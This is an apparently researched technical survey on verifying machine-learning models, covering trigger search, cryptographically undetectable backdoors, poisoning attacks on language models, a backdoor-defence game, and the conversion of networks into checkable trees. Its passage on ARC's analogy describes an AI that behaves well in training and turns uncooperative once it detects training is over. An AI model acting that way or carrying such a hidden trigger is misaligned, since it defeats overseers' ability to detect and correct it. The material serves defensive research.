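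This shortcut is sound but incomplete. If one tree's output falls by 1 at some threshold and another's rises by 2 at the same threshold, the sum rises, but the first tree fails its check. The shortcut worked here because the training software had forced the model to be monotone in three features, including shaking. These constraints lowered accuracy to 69.3%, from 82.5% for an unconstrained model. In the unconstrained model, the solver found a site where increasing the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 times the acceleration of gravity lowered the predicted risk.

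The constrained model still violated other requirements. It should never predict sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, but the solver found a counterexample with groundwater at 5.014 metres, only 11 metres from an open face. Monotonicity ensures that deeper groundwater never raises the predicted risk, but it doesn't ensure that the risk falls below the threshold at any particular depth.

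Shapley values would not have drawn attention to such a violation. At one site with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the unconstrained model predicted sliding with 91% confidence, and the Shapley values ranked groundwater as the least important of the four features. That ranking describes the model correctly, since groundwater had almost no influence on the prediction. But an engineer who looked only at the most important features would have seen strong shaking, a steep slope and a nearby open face, and had little reason to question the prediction.

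## Finding planted backdoors in different model classes

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only on rare or secret inputs, called triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could make the classifier approve any application in which the last digits of the requested amount follow a secret pattern, and sell the pattern to applicants. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on past applications is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because hardly any of them will contain the pattern.

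A robustness query checks the inputs near a known input. Someone looking for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger, which may be far from any input they would think to check. But the bank may not need to find the trigger in advance. If it can recognise a trigger when an application contains one, it can hold that application back without knowing what other triggers exist.

### Searching a model for triggers

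Wurm defines a trigger as values for a given set of features (the patch, such as one corner of an image) that force a chosen class whatever the other features are. For ReLU networks and a finite list of values, deciding whether a trigger exists is the $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem from the first section. Wurm observes that practical detectors such as Neural Cleanse test many candidate triggers. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no complete detector can replace this search with a polynomial number of robustness checks.

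Some detectors let the values in the patch vary continuously so that they can search by following gradients, which can cause false alarms. Wurm's network for the clause $(u \lor \lnot u)$ outputs 1 at $u = 0$ and at $u = 1$, but 0 at $u = \tfrac12$, where both literals count as false. If an output below ½ means the target class, a continuous search reports the trigger $u = \tfrac12$, although neither of the permitted values 0 and 1 has this effect. It is an open question whether the search is also $\Sigma_2^P$-complete when triggers may take any real value.

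Searching for triggers is hard even in a single decision tree. A tree can encode the formula $(a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot a \lor c \lor d)$ by testing an extra feature $s$ at its root. It checks the first clause if $s$ is false and the second if $s$ is true, and outputs 1 if that clause is true. Values for $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ force the output 1 for both values of $s$ exactly when they satisfy the formula. For $m$ clauses, about $\log_2 m$ extra features can select the clause, and the tree needs only about $4m$ leaves. One pass over the leaves is also enough to check any candidate trigger, so the search is NP-complete for single trees.

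A trigger in this sense need not be a backdoor. In a loan classifier that nobody has tampered with, a very high income might guarantee approval whatever the other features are.

### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

Wurm's theorem is a worst-case result, so it leaves open whether the backdoors that attackers actually plant are hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some are. Their attacker runs a standard training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. For certain networks with one hidden layer, no efficient algorithm can then distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and the training data. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. This is an average-case result, because it applies to the models the attacker's procedure typically produces. Wurm points out that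 neither result implies the other.

Undetectable backdoors would also limit robustness verification. Suppose a training algorithm always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Each backdoored classifier would have a counterexample close to every input, yet no efficient algorithm could distinguish it from a robust one. An exact robustness verifier would distinguish the two, so it could not run efficiently on these models.

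Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that one of the 2022 constructions is weak because people without the secret key can find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. Their own backdoor works in a class of deep networks whose first layer is random. The attacker can efficiently produce pairs of different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output, and nobody else can. Honest and backdoored models are statistically so similar that even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart. Honest models contain such pairs too, so the attacker's advantage is knowing where they are, and inspecting the model cannot reveal who knows that.

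Several of these proofs assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Unlike the Exponential Time Hypothesis, these assumptions have so far survived the AI-generated results of 2026. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports on four papers about lattice cryptography that Anthropic released at the end of November. One describes a new quantum attack that would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems.

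An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data is much weaker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that the model must learn from labelled examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack also fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When recovering the rule was a cryptographically hard problem, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs examples of triggers, and an attacker can make those hard to obtain.

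### A game about one input

Because inspecting the model can fail, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives as an input. They define a game for models that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a model $f$ from a given class and a probability distribution over inputs.
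2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ at $x^*$, but a random input may reveal a disagreement with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either $f$ and a new random input or $f^*$ and $x^*$.
5. The defender may read the whole model and run it on further random inputs, and wins by correctly deciding whether the given input is the trigger.

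Random guessing succeeds half the time. A model class is defendable if some detection method succeeds with high probability against every attacker. The guarantee is therefore worst-case over models and distributions, but average-case over triggers.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be impossible in general, because the attacker could take two models that disagree on a single input and call either one the original. Defence can also fail if the attacker knows $x^*$ before choosing $f$. For example, in the class of models that output 1 on exactly one input, $f$ could output 1 at $x^*$ and $f^*$ at some other random input, which in effect removes a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would almost always see a model that outputs 1 at one random point, together with an unrelated input.

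### Defence by relearning

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The best achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

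If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/d$, the attacker can use $d$ equally likely inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible, pick a pattern at random, and reverse the output at the trigger. The new pattern is as plausible as the original, so the defender can only guess whether an output was reversed.

For smaller $\varepsilon$, the defender labels a random sample of inputs with the given model and uses the sample to predict the output on the suspicious input. A sample of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including one on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the model's output. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

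The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, but a polynomial-time learning algorithm can replace it if the class is efficiently learnable. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, meaning that a polynomial-time defender wins with high probability whenever $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial. Perceptrons are an example, because linear programming can find weights that fit any sample labelled by a perceptron.

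The converse is false, because an artificial class of random functions is defendable but not efficiently learnable. Any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permissible $f^*$ to choose.

### Decision trees

For a single decision tree with 0/1 features and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to follow the input to its leaf, count the distinct features tested on the way, and flag the input if there are too many.

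Suppose the original tree has at most 1,000 leaves, the defender wants to win 99% of the time, and $\varepsilon$ is just below $10^{-10}$. The alarm then goes off when an input reaches a leaf that depends on 17 or more features. A leaf that depends on $k$ features receives $2^{-k}$ of all inputs, so in the original tree, false alarms occur on at most $1{,}000/2^{17}$, or about 0.8%, of inputs.

The trigger is random too, so in over 99% of games it reaches a leaf of the original tree that depends on at most 16 features. If the backdoored tree also tested at most 16 features on the trigger, the two paths would test at most 32 features between them. Every input that agrees with the trigger on those features would reach the same two leaves, where the trees disagree. The trees would then disagree on at least $2^{-32}$ of all inputs, or about $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$, which exceeds $\varepsilon$.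 The backdoored tree must therefore test at least 17 features on the trigger, so the defender catches it. In general, for $s$ leaves and an error probability $\delta$, the defender raises the alarm if the tree tests $k$ features on the input and $2^{-k} \le \delta/s$. The proof requires $\varepsilon < \delta^2/s^2$.

This test takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no examples, whereas any learning algorithm needs many. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) gives an algorithm that learns trees of size $s$ over $n$ features in time $n^{O(\log s)}$ under any input distribution. A defender who holds the tree can also run it on chosen inputs, which makes learning possible in polynomial time if inputs are uniform. Relearning would therefore also defend trees, but much more slowly than this test.

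The proof depends on uniform inputs, and real data are rarely uniform. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) shows, under a strong assumption about a lattice problem, that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn decision trees from random examples drawn from arbitrary distributions. Under that assumption, an efficient defence for trees that works for all distributions would make them a natural class that is defendable but not learnable. Christiano and colleagues call finding such a class a central challenge.

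The depth test also matters for deceptive alignment, the problem that motivated the game. Three of the authors work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a backdoored model to an AI system that behaves well in training and uncooperatively once it detects that training is over. Such a system's trigger depends on its own reasoning rather than being random. Relearning is unlikely to help, because training a new model could produce the same deceptive behaviour. ARC is more hopeful about defences that, like the depth test, examine how the model arrives at its output.

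### Circuits and obfuscation

Boolean circuits combine 0/1 inputs through "and", "or" and "not" gates. Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if two cryptographic tools exist. The first is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. A "punctured" key lets its holder compute the function at every input except one, and gives no usable information about the output there. The second is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites circuits so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour was the original.

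The original model $f$ is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a random key. The backdoored model $f^*$ contains the key punctured at $x^*$ and, stored separately, the wrong output for $x^*$, so the two models disagree on just one of $2^n$ inputs. A third circuit, which contains the punctured key and the *correct* output, behaves the same as $f$, so obfuscation hides the difference between it and $f$. This circuit differs from $f^*$ only in the stored output, and the punctured key doesn't help the defender decide which output is correct. An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing whether a model is $f$ or $f^*$. The hardness is average-case, since it holds for random keys and random triggers. In a decision tree, by contrast, an exception for so few inputs requires a long path, which the depth test detects.

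The result extends to ReLU networks of polynomial size and unrestricted depth, because they can copy a circuit gate by gate. On 0/1 inputs, for example, $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ computes "$a$ and $b$". Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a construction, though ARC considers it much more plausible that the workings of trained networks are hidden in a looser sense. A defender who knew the original key could easily detect the trigger, so ARC suggests that observing the whole training process might similarly help.

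### The open case of shallow circuits

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether shallow circuits of polynomial size are efficiently defendable. In a shallow circuit, the longest chain of gates grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The obfuscation argument doesn't settle the question, because obfuscating a shallow circuit may produce a deep one. Shallow circuits can add long lists of numbers, so they can evaluate tree ensembles with 0/1 features and ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers. An efficient defence for shallow circuits would also protect these models.

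Relearning is not an option, since shallow circuits are not efficiently learnable if a certain number-theoretic problem, computing discrete cube roots, is hard. A defender could instead look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs, much as the depth test looks for unusually long paths. Thomas Read found an example that defeats this approach. With four inputs, the original formula is $x_3 x_4$, where a product means "and", and the backdoored formula is

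$$\big((x_1 \lor x_4x_2)\,x_2 \lor x_4x_3\big)\,x_3.$$

The two disagree only at (1, 1, 1, 0). The pattern gives a single disagreement for any number of inputs $n$, yet every gate of the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of values on at least one eighth of all inputs. Multiplying out the brackets gives the equivalent formula $x_1x_2x_3 \lor x_3x_4$, in which the trigger makes the term $x_1x_2x_3$ true. For $n$ inputs, a random input makes the corresponding term true with probability only $2^{-(n-1)}$, so the trigger stands out. A defence might therefore have to rewrite the formula before checking its gates, but it is unknown whether an efficient method can do this for every shallow circuit.

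## The size cost of moving to an easily checked model

Rewriting a formula can expose a hidden trigger, as in Read's example. A designer could similarly look for a decision tree that computes the same function as a network that is hard to check. If the features are 0 or 1, such a tree always exists, but it may be too large to store.

### Which functions, and at what size

Some model classes can't represent certain functions. For example, no perceptron can output 1 exactly when two features differ. Other classes can represent every function but need enormous models for some of them. Decision trees with 0/1 features are one such class. They can represent every function because a tree can test every feature on every path and so give each input its own leaf.

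With continuous features, decision trees have both limits. Each leaf covers a box, so no finite tree can exactly represent the rule "$x_1 > x_2$", whose boundary is a diagonal. A tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If it cuts the unit square into 25 equal strips, with two leaves per strip, it still misclassifies 1% of the area.

Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, compare classes of models that can represent every function of 0/1 features. They call one class at least as succinct as another if every model in the second has an equivalent in the first that is at most polynomially larger. The equivalent only has to exist, and finding it may take a very long time.

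ReLU networks are at least as succinct as decision trees in this sense. For a leaf whose path makes $k$ tests, a single ReLU unit adds the $k$ literals on the path and subtracts $k - 1$. On 0/1 inputs, it outputs 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise, so a tree with $n$ leaves becomes a network with $n$ units. *Sparse tree-based initialization for neural networks* (2022) gives a similar exact translation into three layers, and converts random forests and boosted trees by placing the networks for their trees side by side. Converting a ReLU network into a decision tree can increase its size exponentially.

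### Parity

The parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of features are 1. Suppose a decision tree computes the parity of 20 features. If a path left one feature untested, changing that feature would change the correct output but not the leaf. Every path therefore tests all 20 features, and the tree needs $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ leaves.

A smaller tree isn't even a useful approximation. If the path to a leaf doesn't test every feature, the leaf is right on exactly half of the inputs that reach it, so a tree with 1,000 leaves is right on at most 50.05% of all inputs.

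A ReLU network needs only one hidden layer of 20 units. With $s = x_1 + \dots + x_{20}$, it computes

$$\text{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-2) - \dots - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-19).$$

As $s$ rises from 0 to 20, the output alternates between 0 and 1.

A model can be hard to check without being as compact as a ReLU network can be here. Tree ensembles are also hard to check, yet adding up shallow trees doesn't produce parity. If no path in any tree tests all 20 features, every leaf receives as many odd inputs as even ones. The ensemble's average output is then the same over odd and even inputs, so no threshold can separate them.

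A model can also be both small and easy to check. An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a decision diagram in which all paths test the features in the same order. Because branches can rejoin, an OBDD for parity only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It needs one test node for the first feature and two for each of the others, so for 20 features it has 39 test nodes and two leaves.

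One pass from the leaves to the root finds the smallest change that flips the output for a given input. Each node stores the fewest changes needed to get from there to a leaf with the other output. This is the smaller of the number at the child the input leads to and one more than the number at the other child. For parity, the number at the root is always 1.

This works because no path tests a feature twice. Darwiche and Marquis show that decision diagrams without this restriction can encode any formula made of clauses. The diagram tests each clause's literals one by one and moves to the next clause as soon as it finds a true literal. A formula with 400 clauses of three literals needs only 1,200 tests. But a path to the output 1 may require the same feature to be true in one clause and false in another, and finding a path without such contradictions is as hard as 3-SAT.

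### The translation argument

The hardness proofs for these diagrams, for tree ensembles and for ReLU networks all efficiently translate 3-SAT formulas into models. If each model outputs 1 on exactly the satisfying assignments of its formula, a polynomial-time check of whether a model ever outputs 1 would also decide 3-SAT in polynomial time. So unless P = NP, no class of models with such a check has an efficient translation of this kind.

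*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to nine questions, such as how many inputs a model accepts and whether it is monotone in a feature. All nine take polynomial time for decision trees but are NP-hard for random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. The nine don't include finding the smallest set of features that settles a decision, which is NP-complete for decision trees.

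The translation into forests uses one small tree per clause, as before. For networks of threshold units, Audemard and colleagues use one hidden unit per clause, which outputs 1 if at least one of the clause's literals is true, and an output unit that outputs 1 only if all the hidden units do. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) gives a polynomial-time translation into ReLU networks that replaces the sharp thresholds with ramps, each built from two ReLU units.

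Audemard and colleagues also find that all nine questions are NP-hard for decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules that apply in order. The formula $(a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot a \lor c \lor d)$ becomes a list of three rules:

1. If $a$ and $b$ are false and $c$ is true, output 0.
2. If $a$ is true and $c$ and $d$ are false, output 0.
3. Otherwise, output 1.

People can easily follow such a list for any given input, but the list can still be hard to check. Deciding whether any input reaches the last of hundreds of rules is as hard as 3-SAT.

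Without assuming that P ≠ NP, one can prove that no efficient translation into decision trees exists, because some short formulas have no small tree. One such formula has 20 clauses of three variables each, with no variable in more than one clause. There are $3^{20}$ inputs, or about 3.5 billion, that make exactly one variable in each clause true. Any two of these inputs differ on two variables in some clause. If both inputs reached the same leaf, the path to it could not have tested either of those variables. Changing the clause's true variable to false in one of the inputs would then give an input that reaches the same leaf but violates the formula. Each of these inputs therefore needs its own leaf, so the tree has at least $3^{20}$ leaves. An ensemble needs only 20 trees with four leaves each, and an OBDD needs only 60 tests.

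### Unlimited time to search

The translation argument rules out only *efficient* translations. Every formula might still have a small, easily checked equivalent that takes years to find. A developer could then do the translation once and run every later check quickly. Darwiche and Marquis call this approach knowledge compilation.

A result from the 1990s makes this very unlikely to work for every formula. One formula can contain every possible clause of three literals over 100 variables, about 1.3 million in all. Each clause has a switch, an extra variable that turns it on or off. The right switch settings produce any given 3-SAT formula over the 100 variables.

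Suppose this large formula had a small equivalent model that one could quickly check with any chosen features fixed. That single model could then be used to decide every 3-SAT formula over 100 variables. If small models of this kind existed for every number of variables, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

A class that allows such checks therefore needs very large models for some functions that have short formulas, unless the hierarchy collapses. This does not establish whether the functions people want for safety-critical systems are among them.

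### A map of representations

Darwiche and Marquis compare more than a dozen ways of writing a function of 0/1 features. They start from formulas built from "and", "or" and negated variables, and add restrictions one at a time. In this selection, each row is strictly less succinct than the one above it, in some cases on the assumption that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse:

| Representation | Does it ever output 1? | Does it always output 1? | How many inputs give 1? | Do two models always agree? |
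|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any formula | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Parts of each "and" share no variables | fast | hard | hard | hard |
| Also, no two parts of an "or" are true together | fast | fast | fast | open in 2002 |
| Decision diagram that never repeats a feature on a path | fast | fast | fast | open in 2002 |
| OBDD | fast | fast | fast | fast |
| List of all accepted inputs | fast | fast | fast | fast |

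The second row is easier than the first because the parts of an "and" share no variables, so they can't contradict each other. If each part can be true, so can the whole. The clauses of a 3-SAT formula do share variables, which is what makes 3-SAT hard. In the third row, counting becomes easy because the parts of an "or" have no accepted inputs in common, so their counts can be added. The leaves of a decision tree also have no inputs in common.

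The size of an OBDD depends heavily on the order in which it tests the features. To check whether two 20-bit numbers are equal, an OBDD that tests the first bit of each, then the second bit of each, and so on needs 60 test nodes. If it tests the whole first number before the second, it has to distinguish every possible value of the first number, which takes more than a million nodes. For other functions, no order helps. Darwiche and Marquis cite functions that detect certain groups of mutually connected vertices in a graph. A cubic number of rules is enough to represent these functions, but every diagram that doesn't repeat features on a path is exponentially large.

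Darwiche and Marquis recommend first deciding which questions the model has to answer, then choosing the most succinct representation that answers them quickly. Someone who only needs to know whether a forbidden output can ever occur could use a representation from the second row of the table, and moving to a lower row would make the model larger without any benefit. They also note that the most powerful of these representations are unsuitable for people to read or write directly.

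### Converting a network exactly

The map covers 0/1 features, but many controllers read continuous measurements. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts ReLU networks that choose among a few actions into equivalent trees. Each node tests whether a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, so the tree can represent diagonal boundaries exactly.

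The algorithm starts with the whole input space and looks for a ReLU unit that is active in one part of the current region and inactive in another. It splits the region into these two parts and continues with each. Once every unit has a fixed state in a region, the outputs are linear there, and the algorithm splits the region further according to which output is largest. It uses linear programs to identify branches that no input can reach and leaves them out.

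Exact conversion preserves a network's behaviour but doesn't necessarily find the simplest description of it. The alarm network from the first section, which sounds the alarm if the larger of two numbers exceeds 2.5, becomes a tree with seven leaves. The smallest tree for the same decision has three leaves and tests one feature at a time. It checks whether $x_1 > 2.5$ and, if not, whether $x_2 > 2.5$, and sounds the alarm if either is true.

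The tree's size is polynomial in the network's width if the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers are fixed. The exponent grows with the number of inputs times the number of layers, as it does for listing a network's linear regions. A verifier can then check each leaf with a linear program, so the difficulty is now in the number of leaves.

Chang and colleagues tested controllers for two standard simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill (two inputs) and balancing a pole on a cart (four inputs). Converting a network to a tree took less than a minute in every case. For the car, verifying the tree in a loop with the simulated system was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network, but for the pole it was at most twice as fast.

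These times come from a method that overestimates the reachable states every step or two. Checking the whole run exactly was much harder. For a car controller with a single hidden unit, it took more than 60,000 seconds once the run was longer than 38 steps. For the equivalent tree, which has three leaves, it took that long once the run was longer than 64 steps. Even a trivial controller can be hard to verify over many steps, because the verifier also has to follow how the system responds.

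In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) avoid very large trees by including only the activation patterns that occur in the training data. Extrapolating from smaller networks, they estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. An earlier exact algorithm would need about $6 \times 10^{49}$ years.

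The smaller tree matches the network wherever it has a path, but it has no path for patterns missing from the data. A tree built from the three inputs on which Bollig's second example network did well would have no path for the region around (−5, −3), where the network fails, so verifying the tree by checking all its leaves would not reveal the failure. The missing paths matter less to Monke and colleagues, who mainly want to explain a network's decisions. New paths can also be added to the tree when new patterns appear.

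### Training a tree to imitate a network

A tree that only has to perform as well as the network may be much smaller than an exact copy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a network. In each round, the current tree controls the system, the network labels each state the tree visits with the action the network would have chosen, and VIPER trains a new tree on all the labels so far. States where a wrong action would hurt performance most appear more often in the training data, so the tree doesn't use up leaves on states where the choice hardly matters.

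| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward | What the team verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | the pole stays up for ten steps (1.5 seconds) |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | the tree never loses, after a repair (under 5 seconds) |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | robustness at five points (under 3 seconds each) |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | nothing |

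The rewards for the first three tasks are the highest possible. The proof for the pole uses a linear approximation of its motion. For Atari Pong, the tree takes seven numbers as input, such as the position and speed of the ball, which another program has to extract from the screen. An imitation algorithm without VIPER's weighting needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to reach the same score.

For comparison, Bastani and colleagues used Reluplex to check a neural network's robustness at the same five points of Atari Pong. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth. But the network was trained separately for this test, so the times don't compare a network with a model trained to imitate it.

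Switching to a tree added little size on these tasks, and the harder problem was finding the tree. A method that trained a tree on the pole task without a network to imitate reached a reward of only 104 after 200,000 practice runs. Imitation doesn't always produce a tree that performs as well as the network. The survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) reports that trees distilled from networks by Frosst and Hinton did better than trees trained directly on the data, but worse than the networks.

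Later work extended VIPER and identified some of its limits. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts it to settings with several agents. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through the deeper trees, even though each decision follows from explicit rules.

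### Which model the guarantee covers

The 31-node tree for simplified Pong had a perfect score in 50 test games, but verification found a starting position from which it could lose. Near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one test at the top of the tree, and then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

The original network did not fail from that position, but Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether it fails from others. The tree and the network are different controllers with the same test score, so one may have a flaw that the other lacks, and the proof for the repaired tree doesn't cover the network.

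A developer who wants to rely on the proof can run the tree instead of the network. To rely on it while running the network, the developer also needs a proof that the two are equivalent, or at least that they agree on every input that matters. For each leaf of the tree, a verifier would have to show that the network chooses the leaf's action everywhere in the leaf's box. Each check is an ordinary verification query about the network, which the tree was supposed to avoid.

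## What verification software achieves in practice

Queries about ReLU networks can take exponential time in the worst case, but verification software answers many of them within seconds. The most successful tools start with bounds on the network's output that are quick to compute. If these are too loose to settle the query, the tools split it into cases and compute tighter bounds for each.

### Bounds from straight lines

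A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how this works:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad -1 \le x \le 2.$$

The output is zero up to $x = 0$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and falls back to zero at $x = 2$. Suppose a verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 1.2.

In interval arithmetic, the first unit outputs at most 2 and the second at least 0, so the network's output is at most 2. This bound is above 1.2, so the method returns "unknown". The network is safe, but the method would return the same result if it weren't.

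A linear relaxation also keeps track of how each unit's output depends on the input. If a unit's weighted sum $s$ can lie anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the relaxation replaces $y = \max(0, s)$ with three linear constraints:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge s, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(s - l)}{u - l}.$$

These constraints form a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU. For the first unit, the upper edge is $y \le \tfrac23(x+1)$. A linear program over both triangles gives a maximum of 4/3, which is closer to the true maximum of 1 but still above 1.2. A unit whose weighted sum never changes sign on the query set is linear there, so it needs no triangle. All the imprecision comes from the other units, which researchers call unstable.

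Solving linear programs is slow for large networks. A faster method keeps one line above and one line below each unit and substitutes them backwards until only the input is left. The line below the second unit can be $\alpha(x-1)$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so

$$f(x) \le \tfrac23(x+1) - 2\alpha(x-1).$$

On the whole interval, this gives a bound of 2 for $\alpha = 0$ and 4 for $\alpha = 1$. For $\alpha = \tfrac13$, the terms with $x$ cancel and the bound is 4/3, as good as the linear program's. Every choice of $\alpha$ is sound, so a tool can search for a good one by gradient methods on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN, which works this way, won the field's annual competition in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

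Other tools pass zonotopes through the network. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a centre plus a list of directions, with a limit on how far a point may move along each. In the alarm network from the first section, with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the inputs are $x_1 = 3 + 0.4e_1$ and $x_2 = 2 + 0.4e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ lie between −1 and 1. The first unit outputs $1 + 0.4e_1 - 0.4e_2$, the second $2 + 0.4e_2$ and the third zero. The $e_2$ terms cancel in the sum, leaving $3 + 0.4e_1$, so the lower bound is 2.6, which is the exact minimum, compared with 1.8 from interval arithmetic.

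### Limits of relaxations

No convex relaxation that treats units one at a time can narrow the gap between 4/3 and 1 in the two-unit example, because the triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph. Salman and colleagues described this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds of this kind for trained image classifiers, and these improved little on the bounds from faster methods.

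Rewriting the network doesn't always help either. The larger of two numbers is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$. On the unit square its maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024) that no ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. Mao and colleagues showed in 2026 that relaxations that treat several units jointly are also incomplete, but that dividing the input set into suitable parts can make them exact.

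### Splitting into cases

In the two-unit example, one split settles the query. The verifier considers the two states of the first unit separately:

- If the unit is inactive, then $x \le 0$. The second unit is inactive as well, so the output is 0. This branch is safe and needs no further work.
- If the unit is active, then $x \ge 0$ and the unit outputs exactly $x$. The relaxed output is at most $x - 2\max(0, x-1)$, which has a maximum of 1. This branch is safe too.

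The verifier never has to split on the second unit. If the threshold were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the bound of 1 would not be enough. The verifier would then run the network at $x = 1$, where the relaxation reaches its maximum, and find a counterexample.

This method is called branch and bound. It is complete because splitting on every unstable unit leaves only linear programs. There can be exponentially many of these programs, so the method's speed depends on discarding most branches early. α,β-CROWN uses the constraints from each split, such as $x \ge 0$, when computing its fast bounds, and processes many branches at once. It also adds constraints that link several units, and uses integer programming on smaller networks. For networks with few inputs, tools such as PyRAT split the input box instead of the units.

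A verifier for tree ensembles can split on leaves, as Veritas does. In the earlier example of two trees that output 1 on opposite sides of $x_1 = 5$, adding their largest outputs gave a bound of 2. Once the verifier fixes the first tree's leaf, the second tree has only one compatible leaf, and the bound drops to the exact value of 1.

Listing a network's linear regions sometimes works better than branch and bound. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) verifies that a controlled system returns to its resting point. The proof needs a function that is zero at that point, positive elsewhere and never increasing as the system moves. A ReLU network computes this function. A general verifier has to bound the network and the system's motion together over a large region, which makes the bounds loose. Hyperlyve lists the network's linear regions in parallel and checks each separately. The network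 is linear within each region, so only the system's motion remains nonlinear. Hyperlyve lists regions over 150 times as fast as competing tools, and proves stability for systems that leading verifiers can't handle. The paper also proves that verifying such functions is coNP-complete.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP runs all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams took part in 2025. In 2026, 13 tools competed. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for each wrong answer, and gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout.

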